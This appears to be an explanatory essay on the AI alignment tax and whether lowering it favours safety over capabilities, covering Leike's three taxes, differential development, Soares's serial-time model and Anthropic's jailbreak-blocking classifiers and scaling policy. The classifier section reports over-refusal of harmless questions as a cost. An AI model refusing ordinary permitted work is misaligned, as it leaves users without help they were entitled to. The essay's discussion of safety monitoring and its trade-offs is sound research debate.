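# Whether lowering the alignment tax favours safety over capabilities

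## What the alignment tax is and what "differentially good" means

The alignment tax, also called the safety tax, is the extra cost of an aligned AI system compared with an unaligned one. A system is aligned when it reliably acts as the people it serves intend, without harming others. The cost may be worse performance, more development effort or a later release. In their reference entry on the term for the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment researchers, markovial and Dakara warn that the word "tax" can mislead because money is only part of the cost. With no tax, the aligned system performs as well as the unaligned one, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned version. With a maximal tax, alignment removes all of the performance, leaving a choice between an unaligned system and no useful system. They expect the actual tax to fall somewhere between these extremes.

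Many safety researchers try to lower the alignment tax because a developer under commercial pressure will adopt a safeguard sooner if its tax is low. But some methods that lower the tax also make AI more capable, more profitable or quicker to deploy. "Capabilities" here means what an AI system can do, whatever its aims. When safety research advances capabilities as a side effect, researchers call this a capabilities externality. The dispute is over whether the gain in safety outweighs that side effect.

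### From base model to assistant

Most of the evidence comes from large language models, which developers build in stages. In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous amount of writing, mostly from the web. The result is a base model, which continues text and does little else. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares how two models responded to the opening words of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. Llama 3.1 405B Base supplied George W. Bush, then continued with unrelated web-style text about gambling law and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which had gone through the later stages, answered in two plain sentences.

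Those later stages are fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of data. Developers usually begin with instruction fine-tuning, in which they train the model only on examples of questions with good answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) comes next. People compare pairs of answers and pick the better one, and a second model, the reward model, learns from these choices to score any answer. The developer then adjusts the language model over many rounds to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers use this training to improve both helpfulness (doing well what the user asks) and harmlessness (refusing or avoiding what would do harm).

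RLHF is now one part of a longer training sequence that also includes reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Lambert says that RLHF takes more compute, data and time than instruction fine-tuning, and that it modestly improves capabilities. Because RLHF can both increase the resources needed to train a model and make the model more valuable, it often comes up in arguments about the alignment tax.

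### Three kinds of tax

The most useful breakdown of the alignment tax is in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, a post Jan Leike wrote while leading the safety team at OpenAI. It separates performance, development and time-to-deployment taxes.

A performance tax is the ability a model loses on some capability when it is made more aligned, falling from level Z to a lower level Z′. The same model may do worse on one capability and better on another. OpenAI saw scores drop on some standard tests of question answering and translation while training InstructGPT, an early version of GPT-3 fine-tuned to follow instructions. It recovered most of the loss by mixing pretraining data into the fine-tuning.

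The value of a benchmark point is hard to judge, so Leike proposes measuring the tax in inference compute, the computing power a model uses each time it answers. If the aligned model needs T% more inference compute to get from Z′ back to Z, the tax is T%. One way to spend the extra compute is best-of-n, where the model writes n answers to a question and a scorer keeps the best. If the aligned model must always run best-of-2 to match the unaligned one, it uses twice the inference compute, so the tax is 100%.

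Leike's other example has the model run best-of-4 on 10% of tasks, and there he printed a tax of 4 × 10% = 40%. The right figure is 30%, as a reader of the post pointed out. Out of 100 tasks, 90 need one answer each and ten need four, which makes 130 answers where the unaligned model would have written 100. In general, if a share *f* of tasks needs best-of-n, the tax is

*f* × (*n* − 1).

The printed sum double-counts the one answer that every task needs anyway, so it would give 200% for the best-of-2 case.

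The conversion works only when extra attempts can repair the loss, which they cannot do if the model has lost a skill altogether. The scorer also has to recognise the good answer. Lambert makes this point about rejection sampling, a training method with the same selection step, where more answers help only if the reward model can tell good ones from bad.

A development tax is the effort and expense of aligning the model, such as researchers' time, computing, software and payment for human feedback. Leike's "pretty rough" guess was that InstructGPT cost 5–20% as much to develop as GPT-3. He adds that most of this cost does not depend on the size of the model. If alignment came to 10% of the cost of one model, the same alignment effort would come to 1% for a model ten times as expensive. In practice, he expects developers to spend more on aligning larger models because more is at stake.

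A time-to-deployment tax is the delay between having a pretrained model and having a version aligned well enough to release. Developers collect prompts and demonstrations, fine-tune the model, gather comparisons, train the reward model and test with people, in sequence, and each step usually needs some rework. This took OpenAI about nine months for GPT-3. By the time Leike wrote, his team could produce a fairly good model within three months because it could reuse data and code. He warned against assuming that this saving will continue, because more capable models will at some point need different alignment techniques.

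How much an alignment tax matters depends on how the model is used. A product that competes for customers is sensitive to small performance taxes. Leike contrasts this with automated alignment research, in which AI systems work on aligning their successors and do not have to compete in a market. If such work would cost 1% of a new model's development budget before tax, a tax of 1,000% raises it to 11%, which a developer might well accept. This holds only if the successors do not have a much higher performance tax themselves, because otherwise the taxes compound from one generation to the next.

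*Discovering alignment windfalls reduces AI risk* draws the boundary differently, from the company's point of view. It defines an alignment tax as an investment that the company expects to help with alignment and that has a net negative effect on its bottom line over the next 3–12 months. If the net effect is positive, the investment is an alignment windfall. A safeguard that would pay for itself only after two years is therefore still a tax. One that would pay for itself within the year is a windfall even if the company has not noticed, which is why the essay urges people to discover windfalls and advocate for them.

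Recent technical papers tend to use the term more narrowly, to mean only lost performance. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the safety tax as the general ability a model loses when developers fine-tune it on safety data. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) cites findings that base models beat their aligned variants on reasoning benchmarks and that RLHF makes a model's outputs less varied. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) defines the "safety cost" as the helpfulness a model loses on harmless questions, compared with a model without safety training. A method that scores well on such measures may still be slow or expensive to apply, so anyone who claims to have lowered the tax should state which kind of tax they mean and what baseline they used.

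### Paying the tax or reducing it

In a 2020 talk, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano distinguished two ways of dealing with the alignment tax. The first is to get companies and governments to pay it and hold a system back until it is aligned. According to the EA Forum's entry on the term, others can help by persuading individual actors or by arranging coordination among groups. The second is to reduce the tax until developers are willing to pay what remains. For example, a developer willing to give up 5% of performance will adopt a method that reduces performance by 4% but not one that reduces it by 8%. Advocates could get the second method adopted by increasing the loss the developer will accept or by reducing the loss the method causes.

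Researchers can reduce the alignment tax in two ways. They can make a powerful but hard-to-align algorithm easier to align, or they can improve an algorithm that is already easy to align, so that developers sacrifice less performance by choosing it. The second strategy is capabilities work by design, so it can be defended only if the favoured kind of AI is safer than what developers would otherwise have used.

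### Differential technological development

That defence applies an older principle. In *Existential Risks* (2002), an essay on threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential, Nick Bostrom starts from the premise that probably nobody can prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential. People can still influence how fast different technologies arrive and in what order. Bostrom therefore recommended slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, "especially those that ameliorate the hazards posed by other technologies", which he called differential technological development. For example, vaccines should come before engineered pathogens. He counted advances that help offence and defence equally as neutral for security, except those made by countries one trusts.

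In this debate, work is "differentially good" if on balance it speeds up protection relative to danger. Suppose that dangerous AI systems will arrive in ten years and the methods to align them in twelve, which leaves two years of exposure. A project that brings the methods forward by eighteen months and the dangerous systems by six cuts the exposure to one year. A project that brings both forward by a year leaves the exposure at two years and starts it sooner. Only the first project is differentially good, although both produce alignment methods sooner.

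Starting sooner may itself do harm. Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, notes that the date of an invention determines the political and social conditions it arrives in. If civilisation is getting better at handling dangerous technologies, delay has value of its own. He also compares inventions to balls in an urn, some joined by elastic bands, so that pulling out one drags others along. A capabilities externality is one such band. Bostrom concedes that applying the principle of differential technological development correctly is a difficult strategic task, but he thinks it worth attempting.

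*Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) goes further into the difficulty of telling which technologies are protective. A missile shield looks protective, but analysts in the 1980s argued that it would make a first strike more tempting by weakening the threat of retaliation. Bostrom's 2002 essay included superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, among the technologies worth hastening because it could help against other risks. Nielsen suspects that few people would now classify it that way. His objection does not refute the principle, but it does mean that calling a technology protective is a forecast about its consequences, which can be wrong even when the project is called alignment research.

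### Overhead reduction and negative taxes

Two different achievements are called lowering the tax. One is overhead reduction, which reduces the time or resources a safety measure needs without making the underlying model more capable. OpenAI's cut from nine months to three is a fair example, since reusing data and code added nothing to what GPT-3 had learned in pretraining. It did let a product reach customers sooner, so even this kind of saving can have commercial effects.

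An alignment tax is negative when the method that makes a system more aligned also makes it perform better or cost less. *The case for a negative alignment tax* argues that this would be preferable to a tax of zero, because developers who cared only about capability would then adopt the method out of self-interest. Its main example is RLHF. Reducing a safeguard's overhead at best removes a reason to skip it, while a negative tax gives developers a reason to use it. However, a negative tax also improves the product that people were worried about.

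Some readers of the essay doubted that a tax can be negative. One commenter argued that the minimum is zero, because a developer could always keep the part of a technique that improves performance and drop the part that restrains the system. The essay's defenders answered that in some techniques, including RLHF, the capability gain is integral to how the technique works. That may be true, but the tax still depends on which model is used for comparison. Suppose a base model scores 100 for usefulness, the same model scores 120 after RLHF for helpfulness and harmlessness, and a version trained for helpfulness alone scores 125. The tax is −20 points relative to the base model and +5 relative to the helpfulness-only version. The right comparison depends on what the developer would actually have built instead.

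### Three quantities with one name

Another commenter on *The case for a negative alignment tax* raised a problem that better baselines do not solve. People use "alignment tax" for three quantities that can move in opposite directions. All three concern, directly or indirectly, transformative AI (AI powerful enough to change society on a very large scale) and "friendly" versions of it, which do not endanger people.

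- The nearest-design gap is the difference in difficulty between the technologically closest friendly transformative AI and the closest dangerous one.
- The expected gap is the difference between how hard transformative AI is likely to be given that it is friendly, and how hard it is likely to be whether friendly or not.
- The usefulness cost is the average amount by which effort spent on alignment detracts from the capability or usefulness of AI in general.

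Benchmarks and customer preferences are relevant to the usefulness cost, but the danger lies mostly in the two gaps. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the nearest dangerous design takes 100 units of effort and the nearest friendly one takes 140, and that the world has an 80% chance of building the dangerous design and a 20% chance of building the friendly one. The nearest-design gap is 140 − 100 = 40. The average difficulty of what the world builds is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 140 = 108, so the expected gap is 140 − 108 = 32.

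Suppose alignment researchers find a technique that makes every current AI system more useful, and those better systems save 20 units of work on either design. The loss of usefulness is negative, which is an excellent result by the usual measure. The dangerous design now takes 80 units and the friendly one 120, so dangerous AI is closer and still easier to build. The nearest-design gap is still 40 and, if the odds stay the same, the expected gap is still 32. A technique that saved 30 units on the friendly design and 10 on the dangerous one would have reduced the gaps to 20 and 16, though users of today's systems might not have noticed any difference between the two techniques.

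The essay's defenders accepted that a negative usefulness cost does not necessarily make safe AI easier to build than unsafe AI. They claimed only that if a technique improves alignment and capability inseparably, and strongly enough, whoever wants the most capable system will choose the aligned route. In terms of the example, they hope to change the 80% and the 20%. This hope is coherent, but it depends on a claim about developers' choices that a benchmark score cannot establish.

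The test of tax-reducing work is therefore whether it lowers the risk of catastrophe once all its effects are counted. This requires comparing the world that contains the work with the world that would have existed without it, a difference known as the work's counterfactual impact. The benefit comes from developers who adopt a safety method because its tax has fallen. The offsetting effects are any acceleration of capabilities, any extra risks that developers take because they feel safer (risk compensation), and any safety work that others would have done or funded but now do not (crowding out). The balance can differ between two methods with the same measured tax. It can also shift for a single method as the technology around it changes, which is why Nielsen wants independent people to repeat such assessments regularly.

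## How a lower tax changes which developers adopt safety methods

The main argument for lowering the alignment tax is that developers differ in how much of it they will accept. Competition lowers that limit, because a developer that accepts a higher tax than its rivals ends up with a worse or more expensive product. When a safety method's tax falls, more developers will accept it, so more AI systems are protected by it.

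### Counting adopters

Suppose five developers will accept safeguards that raise the cost of running a model by at most 0, 2, 5, 15 and 30%, and a new safeguard raises it by 24%. Only the developer with the 30% limit adopts it. If researchers cut the tax to 1%, the developers with limits of 2, 5 and 15% adopt it too, so four of the five use it. The developer with the 0% limit will adopt it only if it costs nothing or pays for itself.

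Adoption rises in steps as the tax falls. In this example, cutting the tax from 24% to 16% is a large engineering achievement, but it persuades no new developers to adopt the method because none has a ceiling between those figures. Cutting it by one more percentage point adds the developer whose ceiling is 15%. Researchers who want to spread a method therefore need some idea of where the ceilings are, and companies have little reason to publish them.

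The count also gives every developer equal weight. If the developer at 0% has half of all users and the other four have an eighth each, the cut to 1% raises the share of users behind the safeguard only from 12.5% to 50%, even though four of the five developers then use it. For some dangers, the holdout matters out of proportion to its market share, because someone who wants help making a weapon needs only one capable model without safeguards. Harm that grows with the number of unsafe systems in use, however, falls with each new adopter.

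### Why markets keep ceilings low

In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike imagines several companies with equally capable pretrained models. If one company's aligned model is worse at something its customers care about, those customers have a reason to move to a competitor that aligned its model less. Leike thinks "even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive", because a company that is 10% more expensive than its competitors could lose many customers in the long run. Customers who build a model into their own software through an API can switch suppliers especially easily.

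Even a company without competitors would have reasons to avoid the tax, since a weaker model is worth less to customers and each day of delay means lost sales. Leike argues that companies facing competition can't sustain a significant tax unless someone enforces the same alignment standards on everyone.

Leike cites DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, which launched with conservative safety restrictions that got in the way of some legitimate uses. Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer restrictions and reached more users. Leike adds that this is only a correlation, because the products differed in several other ways. The 10% ceiling is also his judgement, not a measurement. If he is right, the developers at 15% and 30% in the earlier example are unusual, and most of the gain from lowering the tax comes in the last few percentage points.

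### From 24% to about 1%

The 24% and 1% in the example are close to real figures. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses classifiers to block forbidden material such as instructions for making chemical weapons. These are separate, usually smaller models that read a conversation as it happens. They are meant to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safety training. The classifiers do not make Claude more capable, so making them more efficient only reduces overhead.

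An early prototype refused too many harmless questions and needed a lot of computing power, and Anthropic conceded in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) that such a system might not be practical to deploy. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, then described an improved version that added 23.7% to the compute used in answering and raised refusals on ordinary Claude.ai traffic by 0.38 percentage points. That rise, equal to 19 extra refusals in Anthropic's sample of 5,000 conversations, was not statistically significant.

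Sharma and colleagues presented these costs as compatible with deployment. A year later Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, wrote that the same costs had limited how deployable the system was. Several people, Leike among them, worked on both papers. The successor paper compares four designs, with compute given relative to the previous generation of classifiers:

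| Design | Compute overhead, relative to previous generation | Refusals on production traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Final production system | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The previous generation used one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the model's answer. The exchange classifier evaluates the answer together with the prompt, which catches more attacks but takes 50% more compute. The cascade reduces compute by running two classifiers in sequence. The first uses about a third as much compute as the second and checks all traffic, and the second checks only the roughly 10% that the first flags as suspicious. The cascade therefore uses about 43% (1/3 + 0.1) of the compute needed to run the second classifier on all traffic. Newer classifier models and a more efficient pipeline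 account for the rest of the saving.

In the final system, a linear probe replaces the less compute-intensive classifier. The probe is a simple formula that scores numbers the main model has already computed while writing its answer. For one openly available model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations for each fragment of text, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The probe sends only about 5.5% of traffic to the more compute-intensive classifier. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the total at roughly 1% extra compute on traffic to Claude Opus 4.0.

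The fall in refusals is less clear than the fall in compute. Anthropic describes the new refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop, which compares it with the 0.38-percentage-point rise in the first paper. The successor paper measured the previous generation's rate at 0.073%, which makes the drop about 32%. The final system also refuses slightly more often than the exchange classifier or the cascade, so its designers accepted some extra refusals to save a great deal of compute.

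The 1% also depends on the size of the main model that the classifiers monitor. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, a 2026 paper about similar probes on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, estimates that monitoring every interaction with a comparably capable model could double the cost. At that rate, a developer whose main model is no bigger than its expensive classifier would add roughly 5.5% to its running costs if 5.5% of traffic reached the classifier. In the five-developer example, two developers adopt at a tax of 5.5% and four at 1%. The paper also reports that probes trained on short inputs failed on long ones, so a developer that copies the idea has to do some work to make it reliable. That work is part of the development tax and isn't included in the running-cost figures.

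It is not known how many developers have adopted this kind of protection because its overhead fell. Anthropic put it into service in May 2025, before the overhead fell to about 1%, so it was already willing to accept a higher tax. Anthropic (2026) says that some other companies have introduced similar classifiers against biological weapons, but it does not report their overhead or whether a reduction persuaded any company to adopt them. The case shows that engineers can cut a safety tax by more than 95% in about a year without making the underlying model more capable, but it does not yet show that the cut led to the extra adoption the argument predicts.

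### A tax that changes with capability

A safeguard that costs 1% on today's models may cost more on later ones. Owen Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *Safety tax functions*, therefore treats the tax as a function of how capable a technology has become. Let *C* be the total investment in making the technology capable, and let *S*(*C*) be the total investment in safety needed to keep it safe at that level. The safety tax is then

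*S*(*C*) ÷ *C*.

This ratio covers both research and the cost of applying its results, so it is broader than the running cost of a classifier.

Some problems are "once-and-done". Builders who learn to use fire-resistant materials can go on using them in much larger buildings, so *S* levels off while *C* grows, and the tax shrinks towards zero. Computer security is an ongoing problem, because each advance in the underlying systems opens new ways to attack them, so *S* keeps climbing. Cotton-Barratt thinks most real problems mix the two. Error-correcting codes solved the problem of noisy signals, for example, but still use a little extra capacity on every transmission.

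He expects the tax to peak in the middle of a technology's development. Weak technology needs few precautions. Mature technology needs only the best known precautions, because nothing important is left to discover. In between, developers pay for both the precautions and the research to find them. He guesses that the height of the peak matters most for whether developers can coordinate on enough safety spending. If the tax never exceeds 0.1%, coordination is fairly easy, but a tax of 1,000 times the capabilities budget would need a very serious effort.

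He ranks how suddenly the peak arrives just below its height. Suppose developers have done 100 units of capabilities work and need 5 units of safety work, a tax of 5%. Another 10 units of capabilities work then raises the tax to 15%. They now need 16.5 units of safety work in total, which is 11.5 more than they have. More than half of all new work has to go to safety for a while, although the tax is only 15%. He ranks the peak's duration next, since developers may be more willing to make a one-off effort. He ranks the final level of the tax last, and it matters because competition has the most time to reduce safety work there.

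Suppose the five developers' ceilings are shares of capabilities spending, and the tax is 1% now, 10% for the next generation, 40% at the peak and 3% at maturity. Four developers adopt the safety methods now, two in the next generation, none at the peak and three at maturity. If researchers halve the tax throughout, the number of adopters stays the same now and rises by one at each later stage, so four of the five developers are still unprotected at the peak.

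In *AI safety tax dynamics* (2024), Cotton-Barratt argues that the safety tax for AI peaks at mild to moderate superintelligence. He reasons that systems about as capable as humans have limited ways to threaten humanity's survival, and that by the time systems are far beyond human ability, earlier ones will probably have worked out much of the theory and practice of supervising them. Automated capabilities research is also most likely to outpace automated safety research in the middle period, partly because progress in capabilities is easier to measure. Automating safety research faster would lower the tax, and automating capabilities research faster would raise it.

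Cotton-Barratt says he is not very confident in this picture. If he is right, a method with a low alignment tax today helps most when its tax stays low in the dangerous period. Leike expects more capable models to need different alignment techniques, which is a reason to doubt that it always will. Cotton-Barratt also wants more political groundwork now, so that developers can coordinate on accepting a high tax later.

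### When the problem is price

The adoption argument applies only if a working method exists. If nobody knows how to align a system, there is no tax to lower. Vivek Hebbar distinguished these two situations in debate notes on the alignment tax, which he posted on the Alignment Forum. He was considering AI that is safe, general and broadly superhuman.

In Hebbar's "alignment isn't solved" regimes, nobody knows how to build an aligned system with any realistic amount of compute, or the known methods need 100 to 10²⁵ times the compute of an unaligned one. In the "alignment tax" regimes, a usable method exists. Its overhead might be between 1% and 100 times, with several developers still competing, or below 0.001%, which is too little to worry about. Alternatively, the leading group might be so far ahead that it can accept the overhead and still use its lead to end the period of danger.

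Lowering the tax changes adoption mainly when the overhead is substantial and competition continues. In the five-developer example, a method that needs a million times the compute is above every developer's ceiling, and so is one that needs a thousand times. Cutting the compute needed from a million times to a thousand times is progress towards a usable method, but that cut alone would not lead any of the five to adopt it.

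Much of the disagreement about alignment taxes comes from different expectations about these regimes. People who expect researchers to go from having no method to one with almost no tax will think the tax is a side issue. Those who believe a workable method with a high tax already exists will see incentives as the problem. Hebbar also describes a more demanding forecast, in which researchers find a method but it carries a substantial tax in a competitive market. People who expect this think the world must both solve alignment and either make the tax very low or coordinate to accept it.

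Constitutional Classifiers fall on the price side of Hebbar's distinction because engineers already had a working defence against misuse and lowered its alignment tax. They are not evidence that anyone has a comparable method for aligning superhuman systems. The adoption argument is therefore strongest for safeguards developers could use now, and much weaker for problems that still lack a method.

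### Cautious and reckless developers

*Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy*, a 2026 EA Forum post, claims that even where a safety method exists, voluntary adoption could make matters worse. "P(doom)" is informal shorthand for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.

The argument has four premises. Developers with more capable AI improve it faster. Cautious developers progress more slowly than reckless ones. Reckless developers are more likely to cause a catastrophe. Without strong policy work, cautious developers adopt more of the safety standards that researchers propose than reckless ones do. Each new voluntary safeguard therefore slows the cautious developers and lets the reckless ones pull ahead. The gap then widens, because investors favour the leaders and the leaders' better AI helps them build its successors. On this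 view, if policy is weak, the world would be safer with weak safety research than with strong research. The post's preferred outcome is strong research, with governments enforcing the resulting standards on all developers.

The size of the alignment tax strongly affects how far a developer falls behind when it adopts a safety method. Suppose a cautious and a reckless developer start with equal capabilities, and the reckless one doubles its capabilities four times, a sixteenfold gain. Suppose also that the tax makes each of the cautious developer's doublings take longer by the same percentage. At a 24% tax, the cautious developer manages 4 ÷ 1.24 = 3.2 doublings and ends at 58% of its rival's level. At 1%, it manages 3.96 doublings and ends at 97%, so adopting the method does little harm to its competitive position.

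The objection is strongest when the tax is cut only partway. Suppose a method's tax starts at 40%, above every developer's ceiling in the five-developer example, and researchers bring it down to 24%. One developer adopts the method and is slowed by it, while the other four carry on as before. If the post's premises hold, the cut has given the lead to less careful companies. A further cut to 1% reverses most of that harm, because four developers now use the method and it hardly slows them.

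Small taxes can still add up. Ten safeguards that each add 1% overhead compound to about 10.5% (1.01¹⁰), which is at the level Leike thinks might be prohibitive. Caution also has disadvantages that more efficient safety techniques would not remove. The post mentions the time developers lose finding the fault and retraining when a model fails a safety check. It also cites Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense as a case of a cautious company losing business.

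The post includes several of these points as caveats. It says safety standards may not slow cautious companies much if research makes testing cheaper, though investors might avoid those companies anyway. It also says business customers may prefer safer suppliers, or reckless companies may suffer failures that set them back more than caution would have. The post gives reasons to doubt each point but does not measure any of them.

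The premise that developers adopt safety methods unevenly has mixed support. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies that adopted safety frameworks similar to the one Anthropic published in 2023. This suggests that voluntary standards can spread well beyond the most cautious developer. However, publishing a framework is much easier than following it when its requirements become expensive.

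### When a ceiling depends on rivals

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set out the safeguards the company would need as its models became more capable. Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. On 24 February 2026, it replaced the policy and dropped that pledge.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) explains the change as a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The EA Forum argument is similar, but here a company that regards itself as cautious uses it to justify its own decision. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive gave TIME magazine a similar reason,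 that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Whatever its rivals do, Anthropic still promises protections against chemical and biological weapons that include classifiers at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers. It says it could put these protections in place alone and at reasonable cost, but that this may not be true of the safeguards that more capable models need. One of those is security that would stop the most capable state-backed hackers from stealing a model, and Anthropic cites a report by RAND, a research organisation, which concludes that this is "currently not possible". So Anthropic kept the safeguards it could afford alone and made the more expensive ones depend on others.

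This is evidence that a developer's willingness to accept the alignment tax depends on its rivals, but it comes from one company's account of its own motives. Anthropic also blamed the difficulty of telling when a model has crossed a danger threshold, and a political climate hostile to regulation. Williams and Freund, who write for the research organisation GovAI, point out that the old policy already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent protection. They had thought it unlikely that Anthropic would actually pause. The rewritten policy may therefore have revealed an existing limit on how much of the tax Anthropic would accept.

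According to Williams and Freund, another of Anthropic's reasons was that its old policy gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because crossing one would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause. A high tax can thus discourage a developer from admitting a danger as well as from dealing with it. Cheaper safeguards would weaken the incentive to avoid admitting it.

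The new policy describes how competitors affect what Anthropic will do. If Anthropic has a clear lead with a highly capable model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it loses the lead. If all competitors at that level can make such an argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their protections, again delaying if necessary. If one competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could introduce at comparable or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily by delaying a release. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, still includes an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

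If other developers behave in a similar way, ceilings rise as rivals adopt a method, and a small cut in the tax can have a large effect on adoption. Suppose each of the five developers adds 3 percentage points to its ceiling for every rival that has adopted the safeguard. At a tax of 12%, the developers with ceilings of 15% and 30% adopt it. That raises the next developer's ceiling from 5% to 11%, which is still below the tax, so adoption stops at two. At a tax of 10%, this third developer adopts the safeguard as well. The developer that started at 2% now has three adopting rivals and a ceiling of 11%, so it adopts too. That raises the last developer's ceiling to 12%, and all five adopt.

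The same dependence can also lead developers to abandon the safeguard. If the two most willing developers gave it up, the other three developers' ceilings would fall below 10% one after another until nobody used it. Williams and Freund have a similar worry about real companies, many of which modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's and may use its rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

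## How work that lowers the tax can speed up capabilities

The main argument against lowering the alignment tax is that the same work can make dangerous AI systems arrive sooner, and that the lost time reduces safety more than the method increases it.

### Four channels

Safety work can speed up capabilities by improving the model's performance, attracting investment, producing tools and skills that capabilities work can reuse, or allowing an earlier release.

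The performance channel is the most direct, because the technique itself makes the model better at its tasks. RLHF does this modestly, according to Lambert, but a classifier that only blocks forbidden answers does not. The effect is also the easiest to see, because it shows up in test scores.

Safety work can speed up capabilities by attracting investment, even if it doesn't improve the model's skills. A safety method may remove a fault that kept a product from selling, and the sales then draw money into the whole field. Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020, defends that work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. A critic commenting on the post argues that RLHF removed such a "commercialization bottleneck", because the biggest problem with earlier chatbots was their tendency to say controversial things. The critic says ChatGPT started an arms race between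 Google and Microsoft, and fears that more competing companies will make AI harder to regulate.

Safety researchers build tools and skills that other people then reuse for capabilities work. The OpenAI team that applied RLHF to language models had to build a good deal of training infrastructure while OpenAI was developing GPT-2. Christiano counts the practical experience as a benefit, since future alignment methods will need engineers who can make complicated things work. But capabilities teams can hire the same engineers and run the same code. One participant in the discussion thought the strongest case against the early work was that safety-minded people had helped train language models at all, more than anything RLHF itself did.

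Through the release channel, lowering the tax can let a company put a system on the market sooner. OpenAI, for example, cut its alignment time from nine months to three. A safeguard that takes less work also shortens the wait at any company that refuses to release a model without one. An earlier release does not change when the system first exists inside the company, so it does little to hasten dangers from internal use, but it brings in revenue sooner and shows competitors what is possible.

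Capability benchmarks measure only whether safety work improves a model's performance. The work may still speed up capabilities in other ways. Anthropic's classifiers, for instance, may make Claude easier to release and sell.

### Soares's serial-time model

Researchers whose alignment work also speeds up capabilities often argue that it is good on balance because it advances alignment more. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, rejects this defence in most cases. He thinks it treats all alignment progress as interchangeable, when some needs many people and some needs many years.

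He illustrates this with a toy model in which aligning an artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI that can match people at almost any intellectual task) takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 divide into five-year pieces that 180 people could finish in five years by working in parallel. The other 100 form four pieces that take 25 years each, however many people work on them. If AGI is 26 years away, researchers can finish the long pieces with a year to spare. If a project brings AGI two years closer, they have only 24 years and fail, even if the project completed all 900 person-years of the other work.

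Soares's example of parallel work is studying how AI systems behave, where thousands of people can make observations at once. Work that needs a new theory or the right concepts is more serial. He doubts that anyone could have produced general relativity without one person thinking hard about it for years. He also argues that fields often advance by building on slightly wrong concepts until a new generation, trained in them but not attached to them, finds better ones. In his view, people who trade time for alignment progress are mostly getting the parallel kind, which the field was not short of.

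His conclusion depends on how long the serial work takes compared with the time remaining, and on whether the field has enough people to do the rest. In 26 years, one person can finish five of the five-year pieces, so 36 people can finish all 180. The table varies these two assumptions. In every case, the project completes the 900 person-years of parallel work and shortens the time remaining by two years, and enough people work on the serial pieces from the start.

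| Length of each serial piece | People on parallel work | Without the project (26 years) | With the project (24 years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 years | 36 | Solved | Not solved |
| 20 years | 36 | Solved | Solved |
| 20 years | 30 | Not solved, 150 person-years short | Solved |

The top row shows Soares's case. If the 100 person-years of serial work form five 20-year pieces instead of four 25-year pieces, losing two years does no harm. If the field also has only 30 people for the parallel work, it solves alignment only if it does the project that costs two years.

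The model also uses a known date for AGI. Suppose instead that AGI is equally likely to arrive at any time between 10 and 50 years from now, and the serial pieces take 25 years. The chance of having enough time is 25 ÷ 40 = 62.5%, and a two-year loss reduces it to 23 ÷ 40 = 57.5%. Suppose also that the parallel work is sure to get done with the project, and that its chance of getting done otherwise does not depend on the date of AGI. The project then raises the chance of finishing both kinds of work in time whenever the parallel work's chance without it is below 92%, because 0.92 × 62.5% = 57.5%. The lost time still counts against the project, but no longer decides by itself whether the project is worthwhile. The remaining dispute is about how scarce each kind of work is. Soares's historical examples of sciences that needed decades of serial thought do not show that alignment needs them too.

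Soares does not object to all alignment research that might advance capabilities. He is much more positive about theoretical work on agents and optimisation, because more of its progress is serial and the people who do it seldom publish record-breaking AI systems. He adds that unusual research may speed up AI a lot if it speeds it up at all, whereas someone else would probably have come up with a mainstream idea within months or years.

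### How much time is at stake

Christiano replies that the time lost is usually small. Safety researchers are a small fraction of the people advancing AI, they are not trying to speed it up, and extra people add less and less when many are already working on the same problems. Suppose safety researchers are 2% of the field and a fifth of their effort spills over into capabilities, or 0.4% of the field's total effort. If progress grows with the square root of effort, removing that share would slow progress by 0.2%, and a system due in ten years would arrive about a week later. The same researchers may be most of the people working on safety, so their effect on safety would be proportionally much larger.

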